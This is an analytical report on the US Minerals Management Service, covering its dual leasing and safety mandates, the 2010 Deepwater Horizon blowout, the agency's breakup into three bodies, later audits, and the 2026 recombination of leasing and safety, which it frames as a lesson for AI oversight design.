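# The Breakup of the Minerals Management Service and Its Lessons for AI Oversight

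## The Minerals Management Service and what investigators found

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) was the US Interior Department agency that oversaw offshore oil and gas from 1982 to 2010. It leased out the outer continental shelf (the seabed beyond state waters, under federal jurisdiction), collected what oil companies owed and policed the safety of their drilling. In April 2010 a well blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico. Within a month Interior had ordered the agency split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. In July 2026 it recombined leasing and safety but kept revenue separate. Governments designing oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) must also decide whether the officials who promote an industry should police it. Whether the MMS is a warning against combining those jobs depends on why it failed, and people who have studied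 it disagree about that.

### From lease sale to royalty payment

A company that wants to drill on the shelf first bids at auction for a lease on a block of seabed. Interior schedules these auctions in a five-year programme, which takes two to three years to prepare. The winner pays its bid up front (the "bonus") and then a yearly rent for the right to look for oil in that block. Before drilling, it needs the government's approval of an exploration plan and then a permit for the well. Once work starts, inspectors visit the rigs and platforms to check that equipment and procedures meet the rules, and the agency can penalise an operator that breaks them.

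Companies pay the government a royalty on the oil they produce. They calculate what they owe from the volume and value of what they sell, minus certain costs that the rules allow, according to a minority report of the House Oversight Committee (2009). The government then has to check these calculations, which determine royalties that the report put at about $12 billion a year. A lease can produce oil for thirty years, so the agency that auctions a block may still be inspecting and auditing it decades later.

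Until 2010 MMS staff did all of this. The government had combined the jobs in response to complaints about missing money, with little thought to safety. Previously, the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, had collected royalties since 1926, and the Bureau of Land Management had run the offshore lease sales. In 1981 Interior Secretary James Watt appointed the Linowes Commission to examine the royalty system. When he announced an overhaul in January 1982, the department believed that $200 million to $500 million a year was going unreported, according to a press release kept by the Bureau of Indian Affairs (1982).

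Christopher Carrigan traces what happened next in *Reform in Real Time*, his study of the agency's breakup. The Linowes Commission blamed the Geological Survey's design. Each of its 11 regional offices collected royalties independently, and its scientists never considered the job very important. The commission wanted a new agency with finance professionals and one central accounting system. Watt created the MMS in 1982 and also gave it the offshore leasing and safety work. The House Appropriations Committee approved, saying that splitting offshore work between two agencies had caused "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". Congress's auditors lobbied for even more consolidation. Most critics of the plan asked why the MMS had not received the onshore leases as well, and did not object to one agency handling leasing, safety and revenue.

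By 2010 the MMS employed roughly 1,600 people in two largely separate halves. The revenue staff, mostly tax and business professionals, worked in Lakewood, Colorado, near Denver. The geologists, engineers, leasing staff and inspectors worked in New Orleans and at other offices near the Gulf.

### The blowout

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon was finishing BP's Macondo exploratory well, under 5,000 feet of water and 49 miles off Louisiana. The cement that should have sealed the well against the oil and gas below did not hold. Gas reached the rig and exploded, and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to close off the well in an emergency, failed. Eleven workers died. An estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil had escaped by the time engineers largely capped the well in mid-July. The Exxon Valdez tanker, until then the source of the largest US offshore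 spill, had lost about 250,000 barrels in 1989.

President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill to investigate the causes. The commission reported in January 2011 that the immediate causes were mistakes by BP, by Halliburton, which did the cementing, and by Transocean, which owned the rig. The government contributed mostly by failing to act. In *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the report, the commission noted that Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests, and that no meaningful federal rule governed how a company should cement a well or test the cement. Nor did any rule cover the negative-pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil and gas leak in.

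Investigators and critics offered three kinds of explanation for why there were still no such rules after 28 years. These concerned the honesty of the agency's staff, the duties Congress had given the agency, and its resources. In the summer of 2010 people often confused these explanations, partly because "conflict of interest" could refer to more than one of them. Hogue (2010), in *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service*, written for the Congressional Research Service, distinguished them. An employee who takes a company's gifts has a conflict of interest, while an agency told both to expand drilling and to restrain it has what Hogue called a conflict of mission, even if all its employees are honest. Each conflict may make the other worse, but Hogue pointed out that they may need different remedies.

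### Gifts, jobs and capture

Misconduct had made the agency notorious well before the blowout. In September 2008 Interior's inspector general released the results of investigations centred on the Royalty in Kind Program. The program's staff of about 50, part of the Colorado revenue division, accepted royalties in oil and gas instead of cash, so they dealt with oil companies as trading partners. According to Carrigan's summary of the reports, the inspector general accused 19 workers, nine of whom had taken industry gifts that included parties, trips and event tickets. Two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. At least one employee held an undisclosed second job, and three senior revenue staff ignored the rules on former employees to arrange consulting work for two retired colleagues.

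These findings are damning, though none of the people involved inspected rigs or approved wells. A compromised royalty office may cost the Treasury money, but there is no obvious way for it to weaken a well's cement. The second investigation had a much clearer bearing on safety. Its report, which Hogue dates to 31 March 2010, three weeks before the blowout, concerned Island Operating Company, a firm that ran offshore platforms, and the MMS inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana. The inspector general found that staff in that office had accepted hunting and fishing trips and tickets to sporting events from companies they oversaw, mostly some years earlier. One inspector had carried out four inspections of Island Operating's platforms while negotiating for a job with the company. An inspector who hopes to be hired by a company has a reason not to record problems on its platforms.

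Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a broader charge than bribery, and the better evidence for it is how Interior made its rules. Interior routinely adopted as regulations the recommended practices of the American Petroleum Institute, which is both a technical body and the industry's main lobby. An industry representative told the National Commission that the institute's safety standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which nearly every operator could already meet. When the MMS tried to require companies to run a documented safety management system that also covered their contractors, the institute resisted for years, and the requirement did not come until September 2010.

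That last episode doesn't fit easily with the claim that industry had captured MMS, though. MMS officials proposed the safety management rule under several administrations, and industry fought it. They also proposed wider reporting of offshore accidents, but dropped the idea when the White House's Office of Management and Budget agreed with industry's complaints about cost. A fully captured agency would not keep proposing rules that industry strongly opposed. In both cases MMS tried to tighten regulation and lost, and in the reporting case it lost to officials outside the Interior Department.

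The usual remedies for misconduct are discipline, limits on gifts, and restrictions on moving between the agency and the companies, none of which requires breaking up the agency. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar had begun on these remedies in 2009, with new ethics guidelines, a full-time ethics lawyer for the MMS, and an end to the Royalty in Kind Program.

### Two duties in one agency

The case for breaking up the MMS rests on its conflicting mandates. A 1978 law required it to promote the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil and also to protect human life and the environment. The National Commission argued that the demand for lease revenue and industry's wish for more access and faster permits pushed the agency over many years towards development and away from protection. Congress had given it no clear guidance on how to weigh the two. Leasing, auditing and safety also need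 different skills and produce different institutional cultures, so combining them in one agency "led inevitably" to confused goals and made the agency easier to pressure.

This can happen even if no one is corrupt. A director responsible for both lease sales and safety knows that a slow permit immediately annoys the companies, coastal politicians and the budget office, while no one sees the accident the delay may have prevented. The amount of money involved strengthened the argument. Hogue records that when Secretary Salazar announced the division in May 2010, the agency's programmes had collected over $210 billion in revenue, and that he called energy development, enforcement and revenue collection "conflicting missions".

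But pressure to raise revenue is different from pressure to promote drilling, and some of the National Commission's examples fit only the second. It listed the blocking of new rules on how to value oil for royalties among the results of industry lobbying. A government seeking more royalties would have wanted those rules. The Deep Water Royalty Relief Act of 1995 also put drilling ahead of revenue. Congress waived royalties on many new leases in more than 200 metres of water to get companies drilling there, and the MMS later credited the law with record lease sales in 1997 and 1998. If a conflict of duties did harm at the MMS, it more likely came from combining leasing with safety regulation than from having the royalty collectors in Colorado in the same agency.

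When an agency's duties conflict, the duties need to change. Congress can put safety first or give the duties to different organisations with different heads. The National Commission recommended an independent safety agency inside Interior. It thought Salazar's three-way division was a significant improvement but left safety officials too exposed to the pressure for production.

### Not enough people who understood deep water

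The agency was also small, and its work had grown faster than its staff. The MMS had 55 inspectors in 1985 and 58 some twenty years later. In 2010, about 60 inspectors covered almost 4,000 facilities in the Gulf. Meanwhile, the industry had moved into water a mile deep, with higher pressures and new equipment, and relied on specialist contractors, whom the MMS did not directly regulate, for much of the critical work.

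William Reilly, co-chair of the National Commission, said at a hearing in December 2010 that regulators and inspectors had "failed utterly" to keep up with deepwater technology. He was responding to a staff paper that faulted the inspectors' technical knowledge, their closeness to industry and the department's shortage of resources, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010). *Oil and Gas Management*, testimony from the Government Accountability Office, drew on the office's finding in March 2010, a month before the blowout, that Interior had trouble hiring and training the technical staff it needed. During the spill, the government turned increasingly to experts from industry and other departments once the limits of the MMS's own scientific knowledge became apparent, according to another commission staff paper described in Snow's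 *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well oil spill*.

An agency short of expertise fails in ways that can look like capture. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reported that the MMS had accepted a BP spill-response plan that listed walruses among the mammals of the Gulf of Mexico and did not discuss how to stop a deepwater blowout. The newspaper presented this as the work of an agency quick to sell leases and approve drilling. That may be right, but one would also expect such lapses from officials with too many plans to read. The same applies to the borrowed industry standards, because a regulator without the engineers to write a cementing rule can only copy one from people who have them or do without. The newspaper also found that six years before the disaster, a consultant had told the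 MMS that blowout preventers might not work in deep water, and the agency required no change. That is harder to excuse as a lack of expertise, because the consultant had supplied it.

Fixing a staff shortage takes money for salaries that compete with the industry's, for training and for more inspectors. Splitting an agency does not by itself provide that money, and it may make the shortage worse because two bureaus need two sets of managers.

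The National Commission thought that these explanations compounded one another, and it recommended more resources and better risk assessment as well as a new agency. The dispute over structure is therefore about how much of the failure MMS's combination of duties explains once the other causes are taken into account.

### Was the structure to blame?

Carrigan, a scholar of regulation who expanded on the subject in the 2017 book *Structured to Fail?*, thinks it explains little. The argument has two parts, one about how the agency worked internally and one about those it answered to.

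Even before the breakup, the agency's revenue and safety divisions were based in different states, hired from different professions and cooperated badly. A committee commissioned by Interior complained in 2007 that the revenue and offshore divisions needed to share more of their electronic data. Accountants in Colorado who struggled to get production figures from the Gulf offices seem unlikely to have controlled those offices. The agency also did poorly at collecting revenue, the duty that supposedly dominated it. From 1986 to 2009, Congress's auditors criticized it in 34 reports centred on its revenue work, seven on its offshore work and eight on both.

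Nearly everyone outside the agency who had influence over it wanted more drilling. Carrigan counted the congressional hearings at which MMS staff testified. Between 1982 and 1995, 22 of them dealt substantially with regulation. Between 1996 and 2009 only one did, and it was mostly about drilling on land. Hearings in the later period covered finding and leasing oil almost two and a half times as often as the environment and regulation. In 2006 Congress told the agency to try to lease 8.3 million acres of the Gulf within a year, close to 70 percent of which had been off limits. President Bush opened almost the whole continental shelf to exploration in 2008, and President Obama announced his own expansion three weeks before the blowout.

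Voters' priorities had shifted as well. In April 1990, Americans polled by Gallup put the environment ahead of economic growth by nearly four to one. By early 2010, growth led by 15 percentage points. Voters had some reason to be at ease about drilling, since offshore operations spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years to 2009, against more than 430,000 in the ten years before that. On this reading, the MMS leaned towards production because elected politicians told it to, with public support, and any agency under the same politicians would have done the same. Carrigan adds that before the spill, no bill to redesign the agency had proposed splitting it up, and several would have made it bigger.

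This badly weakens the revenue part of the National Commission's case. The commissioners acknowledged, in the same sentence that called the confusion of goals inevitable, that the revenue and offshore divisions were separate, but they did not explain how the confusion spread from one to the other. Their best reply would be that both divisions answered to the same director and secretary, so pressure for money could act on those two officials without passing between the divisions.

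The part about leasing and safety is better supported by Carrigan's evidence on organisation. Carrigan describes the offshore division as a tightly knit programme in which resource evaluation, leasing and regulation overlapped and often used the same studies. The arrangement had caused no complaint before 2010, but a problem could have gone unnoticed, particularly in a period when Congress had all but stopped asking about safety.

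The political evidence is also open to more than one reading. Gallup asked about growth and the environment, not about well safety, and people can want more oil and still want safe wells. If the National Commission is right that companies "successfully sought congressional and political intervention" to speed up permit reviews, industry was partly responsible for Congress's enthusiasm. Even if Carrigan is right that the pressure came from elected politicians, an advocate of structural separation (different organisations for promotion and safety, each with its own head, staff and budget) could answer that safety officials need protection from exactly that pressure. But the same politicians would choose the safety body's head and vote on its budget, and Carrigan's evidence makes it doubtful that they would have used either power to slow drilling in, say, 2006.

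### The comparison with Europe

The National Commission reported that from 2004 to 2009, offshore oil and gas workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in US waters as in European waters. The figures came from two industry associations. A shorter series came from an international forum of regulators, and in that series "Europe" meant Britain, Norway and the Netherlands. Because many of the same companies work on both sides of the Atlantic, the commissioners reasoned that the danger must depend on the cultures and regulatory systems under which the companies operated, not on the business itself.

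That inference is reasonable as far as it goes, but "regulatory system" covers more than the organisation chart. By then, Britain and Norway had separated safety from leasing and had also changed what they asked of companies. After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain began to require a "safety case", in which the operator must show the regulator that it has identified an installation's hazards and can control them. American rules mostly prescribed equipment and procedures, and left safety management voluntary. The National Commission noted that many people credit the management approach with Europe's better record. Comparing totals cannot separate the effects of the two changes, and other differences, such as the kind of work or the mix of contractors, may also affect the totals.

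The death rate is also a poor guide to the risk of a blowout. Most safety statistics record accidents to individual workers, such as falls and crushed hands, while disasters come from failures to control the industrial process. BP reported that its injury and spill rates had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999, but in that period its Texas City refinery exploded and killed 15 people. Its recent drilling record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent before the Macondo blowout. The United States also had the highest reported rate of offshore deaths among its peers but the lowest reported rate of injuries, which the National Commission took as a sign that many injuries went unrecorded.

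A better test would compare one country before and after it changed only its regulator's structure. The United States in 2010 doesn't meet that condition, because Interior introduced new rules on well design, blowout preventers and safety management while it was breaking up the MMS.

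## How the agency was divided and how the division worked

On 19 May 2010, with oil still flowing from the Macondo well, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar signed Secretary's Order 3299, which divided the work of the MMS among three new bodies. He did not need a vote in Congress because a 1950 reorganisation plan lets the secretary move duties within the department. James Watt had created the MMS in 1982 with the same kind of order.

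### Three bodies, two supervisors

The division took sixteen months. In June 2010 Salazar renamed the MMS the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE) and put Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, in charge. The staff of this interim agency continued leasing, permitting and inspecting under one director while they worked out how to separate those jobs. Revenue collection was separated first, on 1 October 2010, when the Office of Natural Resources Revenue (ONRR) opened. A year later BOEMRE was split into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which took over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which took over safety. The table draws on the final version of the order, the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management* (2011), and on the department's announcement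 when the work was complete (Interior Department, 2011).

| Body | Main tasks | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| ONRR, from October 2010 | Collecting, auditing and distributing royalties and other revenue, onshore and offshore | Assistant Secretary for Policy, Management and Budget |
| BOEM, from October 2011 | Leasing, resource evaluation, environmental review, exploration and development plans | Assistant Secretary for Land and Minerals Management |
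| BSEE, from October 2011 | Safety rules, drilling permits, inspections, investigations, penalties, spill response | Assistant Secretary for Land and Minerals Management |

Moving the revenue staff was fairly simple, since most of them already worked in Colorado, apart from the rest of the agency. Leasing and safety were harder to separate. A company now took its exploration plan to BOEM and its application for a drilling permit to BSEE, so the two bureaus had to keep exchanging information about the same project. Salazar's first plan made BSEE the smallest of the three, with 300 of the agency's 1,700 employees, and gave BOEM and ONRR 700 each (Snow, 2010, *Salazar moves revenue duties out of MMS; details restructuring*).

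From the start, the separation had one gap, which was offshore wind and other renewables. BOEM both promoted this small industry and handled its inspection and enforcement until the assistant secretary judged that there was enough activity to justify transferring those duties.

The revenue office (ONRR) got its own chain of command, while the leasing bureau (BOEM) and the safety bureau (BSEE) answered to the same assistant secretary. The division therefore separated safety more from revenue collection, which had the weakest connection to the blowout, than from leasing, which was more likely to have conflicted with safety.

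Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports government staff who raise concerns about their agencies, objected to the breakup the day after Salazar signed the order. PEER's *Why the Breakup of MMS Won't Work* argued that the conflicts were "merely elevated, not eliminated", because the political appointees supervising the new bodies had their own energy and revenue targets. It added that the same managers would stay and that specialists who reported problems would have no new protection from retaliation. PEER wanted the government to consider moving safety to the Coast Guard, environmental work to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and royalty collection to the Treasury.

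PEER was right that the reorganisation moved the conflict up a level, but this made the conflict more likely to reach senior officials. A single MMS director could trade safety off against leasing without anyone above finding out. After 2011 there were two directors, and if they disagreed, the assistant secretary would probably hear about it. Walter Cruickshank, a former acting director of BOEM, observed that having a separate bureau put a safety official in regular leadership meetings. That official could still lose every argument, and their influence depended on who else was in the room. Moving safety to the Coast Guard would have taken it out of the interior secretary's control but not the president's, and presidents of both parties had been opening new areas to drilling.

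### What the National Commission wanted instead

Salazar ordered the division before the National Commission existed. He signed his order on 19 May 2010, two days before President Obama created the commission in *Executive Order 13543* (2010), and the commission did not report until the following January. Later accounts often credit the commission with the division anyway. For example, the National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023), a chapter in a longer study of offshore safety, describes Salazar as acting in response to recommendations from the commission and others. The commission may have influenced the details. On 19 January 2011, after its report came out, Salazar and Bromwich announced how BOEM and BSEE would separate, and Bromwich later told Congress that his team had considered the commission's recommendations.

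The mistake makes the division look like the investigators' recommendation. Reilly, the commission's co-chair, called the split "a move to the good" but "not enough", according to KUNC's *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched* (2011).

The National Commission also proposed three bodies, and it also kept the safety authority inside Interior, so that it could coordinate with the leasing office. The differences lay in how the authority would get its head, its powers and its money. The president would appoint a director with an engineering or technical background for a term of five to six years, and the Senate would confirm the choice. A term of that length outlasts a presidential one, so a director need not leave when the White House changes hands. (This protects a director only if the president cannot easily dismiss them partway through.)

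Congress would give the authority its own founding statute, combining safety duties then spread across several laws and agencies. The authority would write the safety rules, approve or refuse permits, and carry out unannounced inspections. It would also judge whether companies were fit to hold leases and comment on planned lease sales, which would have involved safety officials before the government sold any leases.

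The commissioners wanted the offshore industry to pay for this through fees, as telecommunications companies do for the Federal Communications Commission. They also wanted engineers and inspectors to earn salaries like those at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. At the time, inspection fees raised about $10 million a year, or 3 percent of BOEMRE's budget. Higher fees would have made the regulator less dependent on the annual budget, although Congress would still have had to approve them. In July 2011 Bromwich complained, in testimony published as the Interior Department's *Reorganization of Offshore Energy Agencies* (2011), that the House Appropriations Committee had left out a requested $55 million increase in inspection fees. He also told Congress that the maximum fine, $40,000 a day for each incident, could not deter companies whose drilling might cost more than a million dollars a day,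 and that he thought raising it would take legislation.

BSEE ended up with a separate staff and budget but no statute of its own. Its director had no fixed term and did not need Senate confirmation.

Britain and Norway had both separated licensing from safety more fully. In 1991, after the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which licensed the oil fields, to the Health and Safety Executive, the general workplace safety regulator. Norway split its Petroleum Directorate in 2004. The directorate kept managing oil resources under the petroleum ministry, while a new Petroleum Safety Authority reported to the ministry responsible for labour. In both countries, a serious dispute between licensing and safety could reach two different ministers, whereas in Washington one assistant secretary could settle it.

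Bromwich's team studied both systems, which he described to Congress as reforms that followed accidents. In Norway's case, he cited the capsize of the Alexander Kielland platform in 1980. But Norway did not separate the two jobs until 24 years later, so it can hardly have acted in the kind of hurry that produced Order 3299.

### Congress never made it law

The National Commission had asked Congress to confirm the reorganisation so that it would last. Earlier, in May 2010, Lisa Murkowski, the senior Republican on the Senate energy committee, had called for each new agency to have a founding statute and a Senate-confirmed director. That July the House passed the CLEAR Act, an offshore drilling bill that would have divided the MMS by statute, but the Senate never voted on it. The House Transportation Committee Democrats' *BP national commission endorses CLEAR Act safety principles* later compared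 the bill's provisions with the commission's recommendations to show how closely they matched.

By April 2013, former commission members had given the administration a B for its response to their recommendations and Congress a D+. Bob Graham, Reilly's co-chair, complained that Congress had not passed a single law to make drilling safer (Efstathiou, 2013, *Panel Report Card*).

Later Congresses did not write the division into law either. The US Code's note, which CustomsMobile's *Executive Documents* reproduces, attributes the end of the MMS to secretarial orders and Interior's own regulations and cites no statute. The order that merged the bureaus in July 2026 gives the same history, naming only Order 3299 and its two amendments. Congress funded BOEM and BSEE separately every year, but that did not require a secretary to keep them apart. Order 3299 was to stand only until the department wrote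 it into its manual or a secretary amended, replaced or revoked it, so a later secretary could merge the two bureaus without a vote in Congress.

### What the auditors found

In early 2011, before the reorganisation had finished, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put Interior's management of oil and gas on its High Risk List of programmes in serious need of repair. Snow (2011) reported in *GAO places high-risk label on DOI's oil, gas programs* that the reasons included the upheaval at the former MMS, revenue collection and the difficulty of hiring qualified staff.

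BSEE struggled in its early years. In October 2013, two years after it opened, the bureau began restructuring itself to address weaknesses that investigators had identified after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. When GAO reviewed that effort in 2016, BSEE was still investigating accidents under procedures that predated the blowout. It also had no criteria for when inspectors should warn a company and when they should fine it.

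The review also covered a smaller separation inside BSEE. In 2011 the bureau had its regional environmental compliance staff report directly to headquarters, because investigators thought the old agency's focus on oil development might have crowded out environmental concerns. In February 2015 BSEE put those staff back under the regional directors. GAO found no explanation for the change in the bureau's planning documents. If the first arrangement was a real safeguard, BSEE gave it up apparently with little thought and without needing outside approval.

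A year later GAO reviewed the bureau's management. BSEE had begun developing a way to target inspections at the riskiest platforms in 2012, but it halted the trial in 2016 because the method of scoring risk was of doubtful use and the instructions to inspectors were unclear. Headquarters had largely left out regional staff who had experience with similar schemes and could have caught these problems earlier. The bureau had also tried three times to develop measures of its own performance, but was using none of them by November 2016. GAO blamed weak commitment from the bureau's leaders.

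In February 2017, GAO added the restructuring of offshore oversight to its High Risk List. GAO removed it in 2021, according to the Energy Workforce & Technology Council's *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List* (2021). By then BSEE had written the missing procedures and set up formal ways for staff to be heard, and GAO had marked most of its recommendations as carried out.

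Conflicting mandates are hard to blame for these failures, because BSEE no longer had the leasing mandate. The failures look more like the troubles of a young organisation with poor managers. Some may have resulted from the division itself, since a new bureau has to write its own manuals and build its own headquarters while drilling continues. But BSEE did eventually fix most of the problems GAO identified, and having a single job may have made that easier. The audits cannot show whether the MMS would have fixed them sooner, later or not at all.

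GAO's most recent review, *Offshore Oil and Gas* (5 November 2026), bears more directly on independence. Companies must have oil spill response plans, under rules that date from 1997. BSEE set out to update those rules soon after it opened in 2011, but the review found that its proposal, which drew on lessons from the Deepwater Horizon, had stalled inside Interior as of May 2026. The review also found that BSEE's exercises and equipment checks to test companies' readiness had declined since 2019, and that the bureau had met its target for the most valuable kind of unannounced exercise only once in seven years. Officials attributed the decline to fewer plans needing oversight, different priorities and fewer staff.

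A separate safety bureau thus failed for some fifteen years to replace a rule that everyone had reason to think inadequate after 2010. GAO criticized the department as well as the bureau, which fits PEER's warning that the new bodies would depend on the people above them. A body with its own statute and rule-making powers, as the National Commission proposed, might have replaced the rule, although most federal agencies still need White House approval for major rules.

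### One bureau, two well control rules

BSEE did strengthen its rules on well control, which were the rules closest to the causes of the blowout. In 2016, under President Obama, it issued a rule that tightened the requirements for blowout preventers and well design and set deadlines for testing the equipment. The rule also set a minimum safety margin for the pressure of the drilling fluid, which holds back the oil and gas, and required some operators to monitor wells remotely in real time.

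In 2019, under President Trump, BSEE relaxed parts of the rule. Operators could now ask for exemptions from the fixed pressure margin and from remote monitoring in certain circumstances. The National Academies viewed the changes fairly favorably, saying that BSEE was responding to industry proposals better suited to particular wells and that the important reforms survived. They may be right about the engineering, since a single margin will not suit every rock formation. But a year earlier BSEE had also dropped a requirement for outside experts to verify that certain safety equipment could withstand the most extreme conditions, and that change is harder to explain as adapting the rule to particular wells.

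Separation did not stop BSEE from loosening its own rules when the administration changed. BSEE's place in the department was the same in 2019 as in 2016. Two rules are a small sample, but they fit Carrigan's argument that offshore regulators follow the politicians they answer to. Defenders of the separation could reply that a combined agency would have loosened the rules further, or would never have written the 2016 rule, but nobody can check either claim.

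### Did drilling become safer?

In its *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023), the National Academies committee listed the creation of a bureau with "a singular focus on safety" among the improvements since 2010, alongside mandatory safety management systems, new rules and better training. The committee judged that together these had reduced the risk of a catastrophe, but it did not estimate how much the new bureau had contributed.

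The committee also wrote that nobody had presented compelling evidence that BSEE or the MMS had acted inappropriately in their oversight. That is hard to reconcile with the inspector general's findings about the Lake Charles office.

The committee based its verdict on safety mostly on expert judgement because the data were poor. It called the trends in BSEE's data on serious process failures "inconclusive". Such failures are infrequent, and the number of wells that went out of control fluctuated from year to year. Companies responsible for 92 percent of offshore production were sharing data with SafeOCS, a reporting programme that BSEE funds, but the programme did not yet calculate incidents per hour worked. Without such a rate, a fall in accidents might only mean that companies were drilling less. Simple counts of spills have the same problem. BSEE recorded 44 spills of more than one barrel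 from 2018 to 2020, according to the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, but that count alone is not enough to tell whether the industry was becoming more careful.

Better rates would still not isolate the effect of dividing the MMS, because so much else changed around the same time. The new drilling and safety rules came in autumn 2010, a year before BSEE existed. BOEMRE was also recruiting more inspectors and barred them from inspecting their former employers. Inspectors recused themselves from assignments more than 50 times in the first eight months. The industry formed two organisations to cap runaway wells, and companies sealed off more than 1,800 old wells in shallow water. Any of these changes could have made drilling or its aftermath safer even if the MMS had not been divided. Since the division applied to the whole outer continental shelf, no region remained under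 the MMS to serve as a comparison.

Some of the changes also distort the accident figures. The government's 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling stopped work on rigs that had nothing to do with the spill, which would have reduced accidents for a while no matter who was inspecting. Later years then look worse by comparison. More inspectors and stricter reporting can raise the number of recorded incidents even as the actual number falls.

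The absence of a second disaster on the scale of Macondo is weak evidence that the division worked, because such disasters were already rare. Companies in the Gulf reported 79 losses of well control between 1996 and 2009, fewer than six a year, and none became a disaster on that scale. BSEE lasted less than 15 years as a separate bureau, while the MMS had existed for 28 years before the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

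## The 2026 merger of leasing and safety

In 2017 Ryan Zinke, President Trump's first interior secretary, considered recombining the leasing and safety bureaus. He said many people thought the split had been an overreaction, and that the bureaus were "not working as well jointly as they should". Michael Bromwich, who had run the breakup, was "frankly baffled", according to Axios' *Ex-offshore drilling regulator "baffled" by Interior plans*. Bromwich thought the overhaul had helped make drilling safer, and wanted Interior to explain its reasons in public and before Congress, as his own team had done. Zinke left the bureaus as they were.

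On 3 April 2026, with little warning, Doug Burgum, interior secretary in Trump's second term, announced a phased plan to recombine BOEM and BSEE in a new Marine Minerals Administration (MMA), according to the Interior Department's *Department of the Interior Begins Transition to Marine Minerals Administration* (2026). Eleven days later, several senators still seemed unaware of the plan, according to Stevenson's *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (2026). Democrats who knew of it disliked it, while several Republicans welcomed the streamlining. The MMA came into being on 10 July, when Burgum signed Secretary's Order 3451.

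### What the order changed

Burgum's order, the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, gave the MMA all the staff, duties and legal powers of BOEM and BSEE. A single director runs the agency and reports to the Assistant Secretary for Land and Minerals Management, whose office had supervised both bureaus since 2011. The revenue office, ONRR, stays under a different assistant secretary, and all existing offshore regulations remain in force.

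The merger is a small change on the organisation chart, but disputes between leasing and safety no longer have to go to the assistant secretary. One director can settle them alone, as the MMS director could.

The order left the most important details for later. By 10 April 2027 the director must settle the MMA's structure, including "clear internal lines of authority" for safety and environmental enforcement. By 10 July 2027 the director must report to the secretary on steps to expand and modernise inspections. Until the director says otherwise, BOEM and BSEE staff keep their old powers. The order does not require the secretary to publish the report, and it gives outsiders no right to sue if the director misses a deadline. Salazar had let staff plan the separation before it took effect, whereas Burgum merged the bureaus first and gave the new director nine months to decide who would be in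 charge of the inspectors.

Burgum relied on the same 1950 reorganisation plan that Salazar had used. An internal order created the MMS in 1982, another broke it up in 2010, and a third put most of it back together in 2026, each without a vote in Congress. A later secretary could split the MMA again with another internal order.

Congress controls the money. It had funded BOEM and BSEE separately for 2026, and the Interior Department's *Budget Justifications and Performance Information Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) included a request for authority to transfer those funds "as necessary to effectuate the reorganization". Lawmakers could refuse or attach conditions. But because the division between the bureaus was not written into law, opponents of the merger need a majority to stop it, where Burgum would otherwise have needed one to carry it out.

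### Interior's case for one bureau

Interior first argues that having two bureaus was wasteful. Each had its own executives, administrators and computer systems, though their work overlapped and their staff already shared offices in New Orleans, Camarillo and Anchorage. The department wants a single review process for a company's plans and permits, which previously went to different bureaus. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore developers, agreed that overlapping agencies could cause inconsistencies and delays.

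Interior also expects the merger to make drilling safer, because one bureau will oversee a project from the lease sale to the removal of the platform. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog by a former MMS official, agrees and calls the fragmented regulation "a significant safety risk factor". The worry is reasonable, since two bureaus that each oversee half of a project may each assume the other has checked a hazard. But the order gives no example of the division causing an accident or a near miss, and no estimate of what the merger will save.

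The department's second argument is that the safeguards added after 2010 are now in regulations, so they no longer depend on which bureau enforces them. It lists well control rules, safety management systems, blowout preventer standards, more inspection capacity and independent third-party checks. It says all of these remain in full force, but BSEE itself loosened some of them in 2018 and 2019. Inspection capacity also depends on staff and money, which regulations can't guarantee.

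Finally, Interior argues that reviews of the disaster traced its root causes mainly to failures by companies, "not organizational deficiencies" in the MMS. The National Commission blamed the companies for the immediate causes, but it also found that the agency's combined duties had caused "internal tensions" and weakened the agency. Both findings can be true, because a safety regulator's job is to catch companies' mistakes before they kill people. Interior could have made a stronger case by citing Carrigan's doubts that the agency's structure was to blame.

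Interior's treatment of ONRR doesn't fit well with this argument. The order keeps revenue collection independent "to avoid any future potential conflicts of interest", so the department accepts that separation can prevent such conflicts. But if structure matters at all for safety, the separation worth keeping was the one between leasing and safety, which Burgum ended.

### Objections

Donald Boesch, a marine scientist who co-wrote one of the federal investigation reports on the disaster, warned that the merger could restore an "inherent conflict of interest" between promoting drilling and overseeing its safety, according to a New York Times report excerpted in beSpacific's *New Bureau Will Oversee Both Offshore Drilling and Seabed Mining* (2026). Burgum had told a congressional budget hearing that the merger would cut red tape holding up energy projects.

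Juliette Kayyem, a Homeland Security official who helped lead the response to the spill, objected to that goal. *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that she expects the push to issue licences to overwhelm safety once one agency handles both. She also argued that safety rules for dangerous industries are not supposed to be efficient, because their purpose is to add friction to the process.

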